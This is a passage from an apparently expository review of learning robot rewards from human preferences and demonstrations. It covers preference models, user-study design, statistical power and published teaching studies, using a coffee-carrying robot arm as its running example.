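The robot in the earlier example loses a point per step, so a clip of two steps towards its goal and a clip of two steps away both total −2. If both clips start five steps from the goal, $V^*(\text{start}) = -5$. The first clip ends three steps away, so its segment regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its segment regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial-return model predicts that teachers will split evenly between the clips, but the Bradley-Terry formula with segment regret and $\beta = 1$ predicts that they will prefer the first 98% of the time.

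The models can also rank two clips in opposite orders. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the second clip's return and the crash comes after the first clip ends. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

The paper tested the segment regret and partial return models on 1,812 preferences about a delivery van on a grid, collected from 50 people who had first learned what everything in the game was worth. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for segment regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for people's actual answers. Segment regret is the better description, but it still leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained.

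Partial return has another weakness. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference between the sums, so the predicted answers stay the same, but it can change the best behaviour. A robot that loses a point per step will hurry to its goal, while one that gains a point per step will avoid the goal for as long as it can.

The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, so false beliefs are a problem for it too. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of the map will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. An algorithm that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will infer that they value the left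 side itself.

Marklund and Van Roy propose learning the belief along with the goal. Their model assumes that people score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is its partial return plus their own estimate of the reward that will follow. They prove that fitting this model can recover the right reward even if the estimate is wrong, provided people judge clips by consistent expectations about the future, but the algorithm has to learn a second function from the same answers.

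### Bringing people closer to the model

Researchers can try to adapt people's answers to the algorithm instead of adapting the algorithm to people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this, mostly in the delivery game. The van loses a point for most moves, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. All participants learned these values, so they worked towards an assigned objective.

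In the display experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or segment regret but were not told to use it. In the training experiment, participants learned to calculate either the "score so far", which is the partial return, or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks clips from the same starting point by segment regret. They practised with feedback and then said which clip had the higher score of the kind they had learned. In one version of this experiment, people trained on the delivery game and were then tested on a space game with different rewards. In the wording experiment, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the others answered which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making".

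The table gives the share of answers that matched the target model when the researchers assumed it made no errors.

| Experiment | People per group | Partial return: control | Partial return: influenced | Regret: control | Regret: influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 39 to 43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
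| Wording | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, answers matched regret more often than partial return, which supports the regret model but also left less room to increase agreement with regret. The display worked for both models, but it needs the true reward, which a real robot's designers don't have. Training for regret did not carry over to the new game, perhaps because it was tiring. Participants who had learned regret found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned partial return.

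Changing the wording of the question takes by far the least effort of these interventions, but it is hard to get the intended effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to direct attention to how a clip turned out and where the van ended up. The answers instead shifted significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decisions.

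The statistical tests probably overstate the evidence from the smaller experiments. They treat several hundred answers as independent, although each person gave about 50, so two or three unusual people could account for the effect of wording. The researchers also replaced people who failed a comprehension check at the end. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Because these removals came after the training, the final groups may differ in more than what they had learned.

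Closer agreement with a model did not always produce a better reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained reward functions on people's answers and counted how often the resulting policies were nearly optimal. The display made nearly optimal policies more common for both models. Training people to use partial return did not, although their answers fitted that model much better. The undetermined constant is probably the reason, since both clips lasted three steps in most pairs. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificially labelled pairs in which one clip reached the destination early. In the new game, training for regret seemed to give better policies without making answers fit the model any better. The researchers judged these differences from graphs, without a significance test, so the improvement in the new game may be due to chance.

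### Helping people express a wish or bending their answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their interventions leave a person's goal alone and change only how the person turns it into answers. One point in favour of this view is that no way of asking is neutral, because every query has some wording and layout. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which tested six ways of collecting opinions with 360 people, argues that measuring preferences is a problem of interface design before it is one of modelling. Some influence is also helpful, since someone who learns that a floor is slippery can give answers that better serve their own goal.

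Teaching people a rule for choosing is harder to defend, and the participants had mixed feelings about it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), average agreement was 6.3 for the regret rule but 4.2 for the partial-return rule, under which the better path is the one with the higher score so far. In the new game, people followed the partial-return rule in 86% of their answers but rated their agreement at only 4.8, so they seem to have applied a rule they only partly accepted.

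This does not prove that the rule distorted their wishes. A person can accurately report which clip has the higher score without thinking it is the better clip, and an algorithm that knows which question they answered can still recover the right reward. But the person must be able to add up the reward. Participants in the delivery game could do this because the researchers gave them point values. People have no such values for how close a coffee cup may come to a laptop. Someone asked about "immediate outcomes" might approve of a clip that ends just before the arm swings over the keyboard, but object to the same clip if asked which one they preferred.

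The dispute therefore depends partly on whether people have stable preferences before anyone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. Decades of behavioural research show that people construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and that they state opinions they don't hold, either to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues are mainly concerned with questions about values, and they accept that preferences based on clear differences in quality are probably stable. Spilling coffee is clearly worse than not spilling it, but people may have no stable preference about how far a robot should stay from a laptop. Where they have none, training could create the preference it is supposed to reveal.

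Researchers cannot tell from fit to the algorithm's model whether an intervention helps people express their preferences or distorts their answers, because fit would improve in either case. A better test would start with participants' own goals. Before any intervention, participants could rank a few complete robot movements, then rank them again some days later to show how stable their preferences are. Researchers would then randomly assign who receives the training or the new wording. If the intervention helps people express themselves, a reward learned from their answers should predict their original ranking better than one learned from answers given without it. If it distorts their answers, the reward may fit those answers very well but predict the original ranking no better, or worse.

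Researchers could also compare the rewards learned from different people. Two people who want their coffee carried differently should still get different rewards after the same training. If their rewards become more alike even though their original rankings were far apart, the training has replaced their preferences with the rule. Having them rank again after the training would show whether it had changed the preferences themselves, which comparing answers alone would miss.

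Interventions that supply facts need a different check, because they are supposed to change people's answers. After each clip, the researchers could show participants what the robot really does and let them revise their choices. If the information helped, people who received it should revise fewer choices than people who did not.

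## How to design a user study of a learned behaviour

Suppose a team has trained two policies for bringing a cup of coffee across a desk to its owner. Policy A swings wide of an open laptop, and policy B takes a shorter route closer to it. The team wants to know which policy better matches what users want, so it plans to have people watch and judge both. The meaning of the result will depend on how the team designs the study.

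### The experimenter's goal or the participant's own

The team could assign participants an objective, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop, ask which policy meets it better, and check the answers against a ground-truth reward. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *CRED* to test a method for choosing preference queries. They told 25 people that a robot carrying coffee should avoid passing over electronics. They represented this goal with reward weights of −2 for each point of the path above electronics, −0.1 for each point above fruit or accessories, and −1 for path length.

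The instruction does not determine those weights. They make avoiding one point above the electronics worth two extra units of path length, but nobody told participants about this trade-off. Someone who wanted longer detours would get a lower score despite following the instruction. Tung and colleagues suggest that a few outliers may come from participants who did not follow instructions, but those participants could also have weighed the trade-off differently. People can also misunderstand the task, which is easier to correct in person, as Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*.

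Even when all participants understand the assigned objective, the study measures their agreement with the experimenter. A participant may correctly report that policy A stays further from the laptop but still prefer policy B because it brings the coffee sooner.

Asking people which policy they would choose for their own coffee addresses the team's question directly, but there is no correct answer to check their choices against. If six of 12 people choose each policy, they may have been unable to tell the policies apart, or they may want different things. To help separate these explanations, each person could compare the policies five times, with the laptop in a different place each time. Someone choosing at random would have a one-in-16 chance of picking the same policy all five times. If most people are consistent but half of them favour each policy, the team should adapt the robot to each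 user instead of looking for a single best policy.

One session can include both kinds of question. Participants first choose the policy they prefer, then judge which policy better protects the laptop. The second task tests whether they can see the difference in distance. The preference task should come first, because an instruction to protect the laptop could make participants care more about it afterwards.

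The team could also assign only the part of the goal that nobody disputes, such as not spilling, and leave the route to the participant. Or it could ask participants, before they see either policy, to mark on the desk how close the cup may come to the laptop. The team can then partly judge each participant's choice by that participant's own standard. If someone chooses a policy that moves the cup past their mark, the team can ask why.

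### Who sees which policy, and when

Each participant in a study can see both policies (a within-subjects design) or only one (a between-subjects design). Hoffman and Zhao write in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction* (2020) that researchers often prefer within-subjects designs because they need fewer participants. Each participant acts as their own control, so someone who is nervous around all robots will rate both policies low without much affecting the difference between them.

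A drawback of showing each participant both policies is that the order can affect the result. People may get used to the arm and trust it more the second time, or they may get tired. Suppose everyone prefers whichever policy they see second. If all 12 participants see B second, B wins 12–0, but if half of them see A second, the result is a 6–6 tie. The team should assign the two orders at random. If everyone who came in the morning got the same order, the team couldn't separate the effect of order from that of time of day. A practice run with a different movement also lets the novelty of the arm wear off.

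Order effects can remain even when the order is balanced. If policy B spills coffee, people who see it first may distrust policy A as well, while people who see A first will have rated it before anything went wrong. The team can check for this by comparing only the ratings of the first policy each person saw. When the first experience is likely to affect all later ratings, a between-subjects design is safer.

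Participants shouldn't know which policy is the team's new one, so the policies should have neutral labels, such as "blue" and "green", assigned at random. An experimenter's tone or posture can still reveal which policy they favour, so Hoffman and Zhao recommend that experimenters not know which one is running. If that is impossible, a second experimenter who doesn't know can give the questionnaire. Hoffman and Zhao also suggest that experimenters tell participants they did not develop the robot's technology. This is appropriate only if it is true.

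If participants compare only A and B, they may prefer one without really wanting either. Adding a baseline, such as a route written by an engineer or a person steering the arm, shows whether the preferred behaviour is any good. For a fair comparison, if B comes from a rival algorithm, it should have had as much feedback and tuning as A. Tung and colleagues' method could redesign the robot's surroundings to make queries more informative, so they also varied the surroundings at random for one of the older methods. They limited the study to three methods to avoid tiring participants.

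### Recording behaviour as well as opinions

People's answers to a questionnaire depend on its wording, their mood and their wish to make a good impression, so the team can also record what participants do, such as how often they reach for the stop button or whether they move the laptop out of the way. Behaviour can be ambiguous too. Hoffman and Zhao point out that someone may stand close to a robot because they feel safe or because they are curious. Moving the laptop could show distrust or a habit of clearing the desk, and a short interview may reveal which.

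At the end of the session, participants could choose which policy will bring them an actual drink. This choice is more convincing than a rating because it has real consequences, but comparing the two can reveal more than either would alone. For example, participants who rate policy A higher but choose B may admire A's caution but not want to wait for it.

### Building a questionnaire

Researchers often use the term "Likert scale" for a single statement that people rate from 1 to 7. That is a Likert item. A Likert scale is a set of related items whose scores are added together. The distinction matters because the errors in individual answers tend to average out, and several items can cover more of a complex attitude. Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, recommend at least four items with five to nine response options each. The coffee study could use these:

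- The robot carried the cup the way I would want.
- I was comfortable with the route the cup took.
- I would change how the robot moved.
- I would let the robot carry my coffee this way again.

Agreeing with the third item counts against the policy, so the team reverses its score before adding up the items. Mixing positive and negative statements guards against people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. Schrum and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of people agreed with a statement and 60% agreed with a negative version of it. But negative statements can also confuse people, and the review makes no recommendation on whether to include them.

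The items should only form one score if people answer them consistently. Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of this. For $k$ items with equal variances and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ between them, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Researchers usually look for a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7. Four questionnaire items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.63, and eight such items give 0.77. A team can therefore reach the threshold by adding items, even if the average correlation stays the same, so a high alpha does not prove that the items measure a single attitude. Factor analysis is a better test of this, but it needs far more than a dozen participants.

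Schrum and colleagues and Hoffman and Zhao both recommend using validated questionnaires. These exist for general attitudes such as trust in a robot, but a person can trust a robot that takes the wrong route, so the team will probably have to write its own items about whether the robot behaves as people want. A single item can be enough to measure something concrete, such as how much someone likes a particular product, and "Which policy would you choose for your coffee?" is arguably that kind of question.

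The responses to an item have an order, but the step from "neutral" to "agree" may not be the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". For single items, Schrum and colleagues therefore recommend medians over means, and rank-based tests such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two ratings from the same person. Totals from a full scale can go into a t-test if the test's other assumptions hold.

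Schrum and colleagues reviewed 110 papers from four years of a leading conference on human-robot interaction and found only three that applied proper tests to correctly designed scales. That count is harsh because it treats as errors some practices that statisticians still debate, and they do not claim to refute any paper's conclusions.

Running many tests without a correction is a more serious error. If the team tests its four items separately at the 5% level, and the items are independent, it has a 19% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 1.25% here. About 11% of the papers lacked a correction they needed. When Schrum and colleagues applied one to those that reported p-values, an average of 40% of each paper's results were no longer significant. The correction is strict, so some of those results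 may still be real. Tung and colleagues used the Holm version, which is less strict but still controls the overall rate of false positives.

Many studies also measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Averaging the six ratings can hide a large difference in one of them. Merker and colleagues compared answering preference queries with guiding the arm by hand, using two groups of 12. Physical demand was 3.8 for queries and 31.7 for guiding, but the overall scores of 17.4 and 24.2 did not differ significantly. Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Median workload in Tung and colleagues' study was between 1.8 and 2.7, evidently on a different scale.

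Measuring workload is most useful when people teach or supervise the robot. In the coffee study, it would mostly show how closely people felt they had to watch the cup. A low score would not mean that the policy did what they wanted, because an easy-going user might not be watching the laptop at all.

### How many people to recruit

Suppose the team recruits 12 people and each chooses one policy. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if everyone had tossed a coin. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 66 have exactly ten heads, 12 have eleven and one has twelve. Either policy could win, so the team doubles the probability:

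$$p = 2 \times \frac{66 + 12 + 1}{4096} \approx 0.039$$

A 10–2 split is therefore significant at the 5% level. Another 220 sequences have nine heads, so a 9–3 split gives p = 0.146. Hoffman and Zhao suggest a chi-square test for counts like these, but with so few people it only approximates the exact p-value that the sign test gives. For the 9–3 split, it would give p = 0.083.

Now suppose that 70% of all users really do prefer policy A. The probability that at least ten of the 12 participants choose it is

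$$66(0.7)^{10}(0.3)^2 + 12(0.7)^{11}(0.3) + (0.7)^{12} \approx 0.25$$

A study's statistical power is the chance that it detects a real effect. If 12 users each compare two policies, three out of four such studies would fail to detect a preference shared by 70% of users. When 9 users prefer one policy and 3 prefer the other, the 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer the winner runs from 43% to 95%. That range includes both no preference and a strong one, so the result is no evidence that the policies are equally good.

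A small study that finds a significant preference also overestimates its size. The preference for policy A is significant only if at least 83% of the participants choose it, and in the studies that reach this threshold, the average share is 87%, while the true share is 70%.

| Participants | Choices needed for the same policy | Power if 70% prefer it | Power if 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 25% | 56% |
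| 20 | 15 | 42% | 80% |
| 30 | 21 | 59% | 94% |
| 49 | 32 | 81% | over 99% |

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, so the team should recruit about 50 people unless it expects a very strong preference. Kaufmann and colleagues found that studies of learning from human feedback generally used fewer than 20 labellers. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) reports that most papers at recent human-robot interaction conferences did not report a power analysis.

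Small studies can also miss real differences in ratings. Hoffman and Zhao calculate that a between-subjects study with 15 people per group has only 26% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and that reaching 80% takes 64 per group. For the same 80% power, a within-subjects study would need about 34 people in total if each person's two ratings had a correlation of 0.5. Twelve people can be enough when an effect is very large. Merker and colleagues' coffee study, which had twelve participants, showed better reward learning but did not show a difference in which methods participants preferred.

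Asking each person more questions is no substitute for recruiting more people. Suppose the 12 participants make five choices each, and 39 of the 60 choices favour policy A. Treating the choices as independent gives p ≈ 0.03. But seven people might have chosen A every time, while the other five chose it only four times in total. Counting each person's majority choice gives a 7–5 split and p = 0.77. The extra choices show how consistent each person is, but the team is still generalising from only 12 people.

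The team should also fix its sample size in advance. If it tests the result halfway through and recruits the second half only if the result is not yet significant, the false-positive rate of a standard test rises from 5% to about 8%. Hoffman and Zhao recommend pre-registration, which means publishing the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and tests before collecting data. For the coffee study, the team would register each person's majority choice as the main result and treat the other measures as supporting evidence.

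### Video and physical robots

Finding 50 participants is much easier if they can watch videos online, but people may react differently to a robot in the room. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments and found that robots were more persuasive, and were perceived more positively, when they were physically present than when they appeared on a screen. In Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues' *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (2011), people readily cooperated with a humanoid robot both in person and on video, but they were more likely to carry out an unusual request, and gave the robot more personal space, when it was in the room.

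*Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* cites two studies that compared real robots with videos and supported using video. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because much of this research is about how people respond to a robot as a social partner, whereas the coffee team needs to know whether physical presence changes which policy people prefer. If presence adds one point to the ratings of both policies, a video study will still rank them correctly.

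The robot's physical presence is more likely to change the ranking when the policies differ in something people have to experience in person. A video can show that the cup passes close to a laptop, but probably not how it feels when the arm passes close to your face. The personal-space result suggests that this could matter. The team could use videos to discard poor policies and then test the best ones with a physical robot. If some participants judge the policies both ways, the team can check whether their choices change.

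A laboratory is also an artificial setting, where the laptop at risk usually isn't the participant's own. Fischer, in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, a reply to Hoffman and Zhao, argues that too narrow a focus on replicable experiments makes field studies nearly impossible and distracts from the effects of context, culture and expectations. The objection is fair for a household robot. People who see a policy for ten minutes may like its cautious route, then find it annoying after a week because their coffee arrives lukewarm. A controlled experiment is still the better way to find out whether the policy caused a difference, so a field study should come after it.

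### Behaviour that participants never see

Experimenters cannot let a robot spill hot coffee on people, so they may add a safety filter that blocks or changes dangerous movements. But the filter also hides the behaviour that people would most object to. If one of two policies would sometimes hit a laptop but the filter stops it in time, participants may judge the two to be equally careful. Merker and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the movements in their preference queries in simulation. Running arbitrary movements on a real arm would have been unsafe without a filter, and with one, participants would have seen only acceptable behaviour.

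The same gap affects reward models, which may later stand in for human judges. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three models that score a robot from camera images and a written instruction, comparing the models' rankings with human evaluators' scores for recordings of real robots. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% on tasks that required a tool, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate example, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl that the instruction told it to avoid, and all three models still gave high rewards.

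Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of bad behaviour in the training data. Failures are slow and risky to collect on real robots, and researchers who train robots to imitate experts usually discard the failures they have. To test this, Tian and colleagues gave one model examples of failures before it scored new behaviour. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding images of them improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding step-by-step scores as well improved it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use.

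The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't settle it. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks. Giving the model successful examples instead would show whether failures are especially useful or whether any example helps. Some apparent mistakes on subtle tasks may also reflect uncertain human judgements, because Tian and colleagues counted any difference in score as a preference, even a single point out of 100.

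Another explanation is that cameras miss information such as force and sound. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these behaviours accurately without feeling the forces involved. Larger datasets that include failures are becoming available. For *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on a million robot movements, including failed ones, from 21 kinds of robot.

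A user study may miss rare failures even with the filter removed. If each of the 12 participants watches policy B three times, the study has 36 runs. A policy that hits the laptop in 5% of runs would have a 16% chance of completing all 36 without hitting it. If none of the 36 runs fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence.

The team can measure failures separately by running each policy several hundred times with an empty cup, a dummy laptop and nobody within reach. If the finished robot will have a safety filter, the team should also record how often the filter intervenes, because people may also dislike a robot that keeps stopping. Participants can then watch recordings of typical runs and failures and be told how often each occurs. Without those rates, someone who sees one collision in four clips might assume the robot hits the laptop a quarter of the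 time.

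## Studies in which people teach a robot and judge the result

When the people who judge a robot also taught it, researchers can compare two results from the same session. The first is a numerical measure of how close the learned reward, or the movement it produces, is to the correct one. The second is perceived behaviour, or what the teachers think of the robot. Teachers might be expected to notice and approve when a robot does better on the numerical measure.

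People who teach a robot may not be able to tell whether it has learned the right objective, because they cannot see the robot's internal estimate of that objective. They see the movements it makes, the queries it shows them and how much work the teaching takes. Most of these studies also assign the teacher an objective, so a teacher who approves is confirming that the robot learned the experimenter's goal.

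### Physical corrections

Losey and colleagues ran two early studies in which people pushed a robot arm while it carried a cup. In the first, ten participants worked with two versions of the arm. The baseline version gave way when pushed, then returned to its planned path. The learning version treated each push as evidence about the reward, updated its estimate and replanned the rest of the movement. Participants had to make the arm keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table, or keep it away from a laptop.

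Participants used less force and time to correct the learning arm than the baseline, and the learning arm's movements came closer to the intended ones (p < 0.0001 for each). On 7-point scales where higher is better, average ratings rose from 1.7 to 5.1 for how well the arm understood them, from 1.25 to 5.1 for effort, and from 1.8 to 4.8 for collaboration. Ratings of how easily they could anticipate the arm's response did not improve (4.9 for the baseline and 4.7 for the learning arm). Consistent with these ratings, participants commented that the learning arm "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about", but that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

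This comparison was easy because the baseline arm could not learn. The second study, with 12 participants, compared two arms that both learned, which are harder to tell apart. One arm updated every reward weight after each push. The other updated only the weight of the feature that the push had changed most, on the assumption that people mean to correct one feature and change others by accident. Participants knew which arm they were using and how it learned.

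When both the cup's angle and its height needed correcting, the one-feature arm ended with more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, the two arms scored similarly on weight similarity, but the one-feature arm learned the height less well. It made fewer updates in the wrong direction on both tasks. Participants rated it better at updating what they meant to correct (p = 0.031) and at not making them undo mistakes (p < 0.01), but they did not feel significantly more successful as teachers.

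One possible reason is that the movements the two arms actually made, including the pushes, had similar regret on average. People could correct errors by hand as they went, so much of the difference would be in the weights, which they couldn't see.

### Watching what the robot learned

In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) showed people the behaviour a robot had learned from them before asking what they thought of it. Ten people used a joystick to demonstrate three tasks to a robot arm, and the researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate well. In one task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the coffee cup it was carrying.

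Most algorithms assume that a person could have given any demonstration, so they may conclude that someone who spills coffee wants it spilled. Jonnavittula and Losey instead compare each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as noisier versions or ones that need fewer joystick commands. A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose the robot considers two goals equally likely at first, keeping the coffee and spilling it. The reward is the share of coffee kept or spilled, $\beta = 5$, and the person's best attempt spills 75%. If the robot assumes that they could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, the attempt fits the goal of spilling better by a factor of

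$$\frac{e^{5 \times 0.75}}{e^{5 \times 0.25}} = e^{2.5} \approx 12$$

so the robot is 92% sure that the person wants to spill coffee. If it assumes that they could only have spilled 75% or 100%, the probability of seeing this attempt from someone who wants to keep the coffee is

$$\frac{e^{5 \times 0.25}}{e^{5 \times 0.25} + e^{0}} \approx 0.78$$

and from someone who wants to spill it, 0.22. The robot is now 78% sure that the person wants to keep the coffee.

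In the study, this method produced more accurate weights and lower regret than two other methods. After seeing what each method had learned, participants rated this one higher on all five scales, including whether the robot had learned their objective and whether they would use the method again (p < 0.01). One participant called it "by far the best and the only one I would trust". The ratings agree with the measured results, although participants could easily recognise that a robot copying a spill was wrong.

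Corrections in ordinary language give a robot less exact information than a push or a demonstration. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), uses a language model to turn typed corrections into changes to the robot's list of features. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it can add distance from the laptop, broaden this to distance from all electronics, and remove a feature that no longer matters, such as distance from a bowl. Demonstrations then determine how much weight each feature gets. FLEX ignores any information about weights in the correction, so a request to stay even further from the laptop would not by itself increase the weight on that distance.

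Twelve people used FLEX and two other methods, one that could only add features and one that started with a long list and could only remove them. With each method, they typed corrections over five stages, and the objects on the table changed between stages. They saw the robot's current movement in simulation alongside the movement they were supposed to teach. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than both other methods for understanding their intent (p = 0.006 and p = 0.031). They also rated it higher for task performance (p = 0.035) and for avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047) than the method that could only add features. Differences in ease of use and collaboration were not significant.

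The numerical result agreed with the ratings. The researchers reran the learning with participants' typed corrections and an expert's demonstrations on a real arm. FLEX reached a high reward and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. The ratings and rewards therefore come from the same corrections but different movements.

In one example from the paper, a teacher correctly approves of a movement but is wrong about what the robot has learned. A phone lies so close to a laptop that a robot which avoids only laptops stays clear of both. The teacher sees nothing wrong and writes "Good, don't spill on my laptop." When someone takes the laptop away, the robot no longer avoids the phone. A teacher needs to see more than one scene to discover such an error, and participants in the study had that chance because the scene kept changing.

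### Confidence before seeing the result

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) asked teachers for their opinion before and after they saw what the robot had learned. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, taught a simulated arm three features: distance from a table, from a laptop and from a person. They used feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, someone drags the arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away.

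The researchers compared each learned feature with the correct one at 10,000 arm positions. Participants' features were much closer in accuracy to an expert's than to random ones. Participants who beat the average on all three features were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result (p = 0.001). They also felt more successful (p = 0.020) and found teaching easier (p = 0.020), but only the difference in certainty would remain significant after correcting for the number of questions tested.

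This is encouraging because a teacher who can tell when a lesson has gone badly could offer more examples before the robot makes a mistake. But the participants had learned how to judge their own traces. In a practice round, they saw the feature their traces had produced. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer account of the work, reports that the researchers also explained what had gone right and wrong and how to improve. In Huang and colleagues' study, where the robot did not learn from people's feedback, participants' estimates of their own accuracy did not correlate significantly with their actual accuracy.

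Seeing the learned features seemed to strengthen participants' belief that they had taught well. However, they saw each feature as a three-dimensional plot and did not judge a movement planned with that feature.

### Better learning that teachers do not see

Merker and colleagues separated better learning from a better teaching experience more clearly than the earlier studies. Their robot began with simulated demonstrations that neglected one feature, either distance from the laptop or distance from the person. The standard approach uses these demonstrations to estimate all the starting weights, which gives the neglected feature a misleading weight. To improve this estimate, Merker and colleagues keep what the demonstrations show about the other relevant features, treat the neglected feature's weight as unknown and assume that irrelevant objects probably don't matter. The robot then concentrates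 its queries on the neglected feature.

The second factor was whether participants received an explanation before the queries. Those who did were told which feature the robot was unsure about and asked to focus on it. Each of the 12 participants tried all four combinations of starting estimate and explanation. They answered ten queries for each of two tasks in every combination, or 80 queries per participant.

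Both factors greatly improved reward recovery, measured by the true reward of the movements that the learned weights ranked highest. The effect was 1.36 standard deviations for the improved starting estimate alone, 1.55 for the explanation alone, and 5.84 for both together. These standard deviations are of the differences within participants, and they were probably small because everyone started from the same simulated demonstrations. The effects might vary more with demonstrations from different people.

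Participants noticed only the explanations:

| Condition | Average workload (0 to 100) | Mean preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard estimate | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Improved estimate | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard estimate with explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Improved estimate with explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Explanations significantly reduced workload and made the queries easier to answer and their purpose clearer. The improved estimate had no significant main effect on any of these. The two conditions that used it had an average preference rank of 2.54, compared with 2.46 for those that used the standard estimate, so participants showed no sign of preferring the robot that learned better.

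Merker and colleagues conclude that the rankings do not support their prediction that people would prefer having explanations, because the overall test was not significant (p = 0.231). However, that test was for any difference among the four conditions, and nearly all the difference is between those with and without explanations. Comparing only these, using the published mean ranks, gives p ≈ 0.06. People may therefore prefer explanations, but 12 participants were too few to confirm it. One participant found it "definitely easier to teach the robot" with an explanation, while another liked balancing the features without being told where to look.

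The ranking shows that better learning did not make the teaching itself more pleasant. Teachers may still be able to recognise a robot that has learned better, but the study did not test this, because participants only answered queries and never watched the movement that their answers produced. Without an explanation, the only difference they could see between the standard and improved estimates was in which pairs of movements appeared.

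A numerical improvement may not be visible to people watching the robot. In separate demonstrations on a real arm, the standard method carried a knife substantially closer to a cat when distance from the cat was the neglected feature. But when the neglected feature was distance from a stove, the movements looked more alike than expected from the difference in their rewards. The feature measured distance from the centre of the cooktop, so an arm could pass near the stove's edge and still score well, though a person standing beside the stove would probably care about the edge.

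Tung and colleagues found closer agreement between accuracy and ratings, but their participants also judged only the queries. Their method, CRED, draws several possible sets of weights from the robot's current belief and plans the best movement for each. It then shows the most informative pair, and can rearrange the simulated surroundings to make the difference clearer. They compared CRED with two other methods. One chose from random movements in randomly varied surroundings, and the other showed variations on the movement that best fitted the current estimate. With each method, all 25 participants answered six queries on the coffee task and six on a delivery task in which the robot had to avoid asphalt roads.

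| Method | Reward correlation: coffee | Reward correlation: delivery | Workload | Ease of choosing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random movements | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Current estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

The figures are medians. CRED was significantly better than both alternatives in every comparison, except that its accuracy on the coffee task was not significantly better than that of random movements. Random movements taught the robot more than the current estimate did, but participants found them harder to compare and more demanding. The ratings varied widely, so this reversal in ranking is only suggestive, but it is plausible because a strange pair of movements can be informative for the algorithm and still confuse the person.

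Tung and colleagues say their results show that users prefer CRED, but the questionnaire covered workload and ease of choosing, not whether the robot had learned the right behaviour. Reward correlation, the numerical measure, compares the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. It therefore works much like weight similarity, and a high score does not guarantee good movements.

### Informative queries that look like no progress

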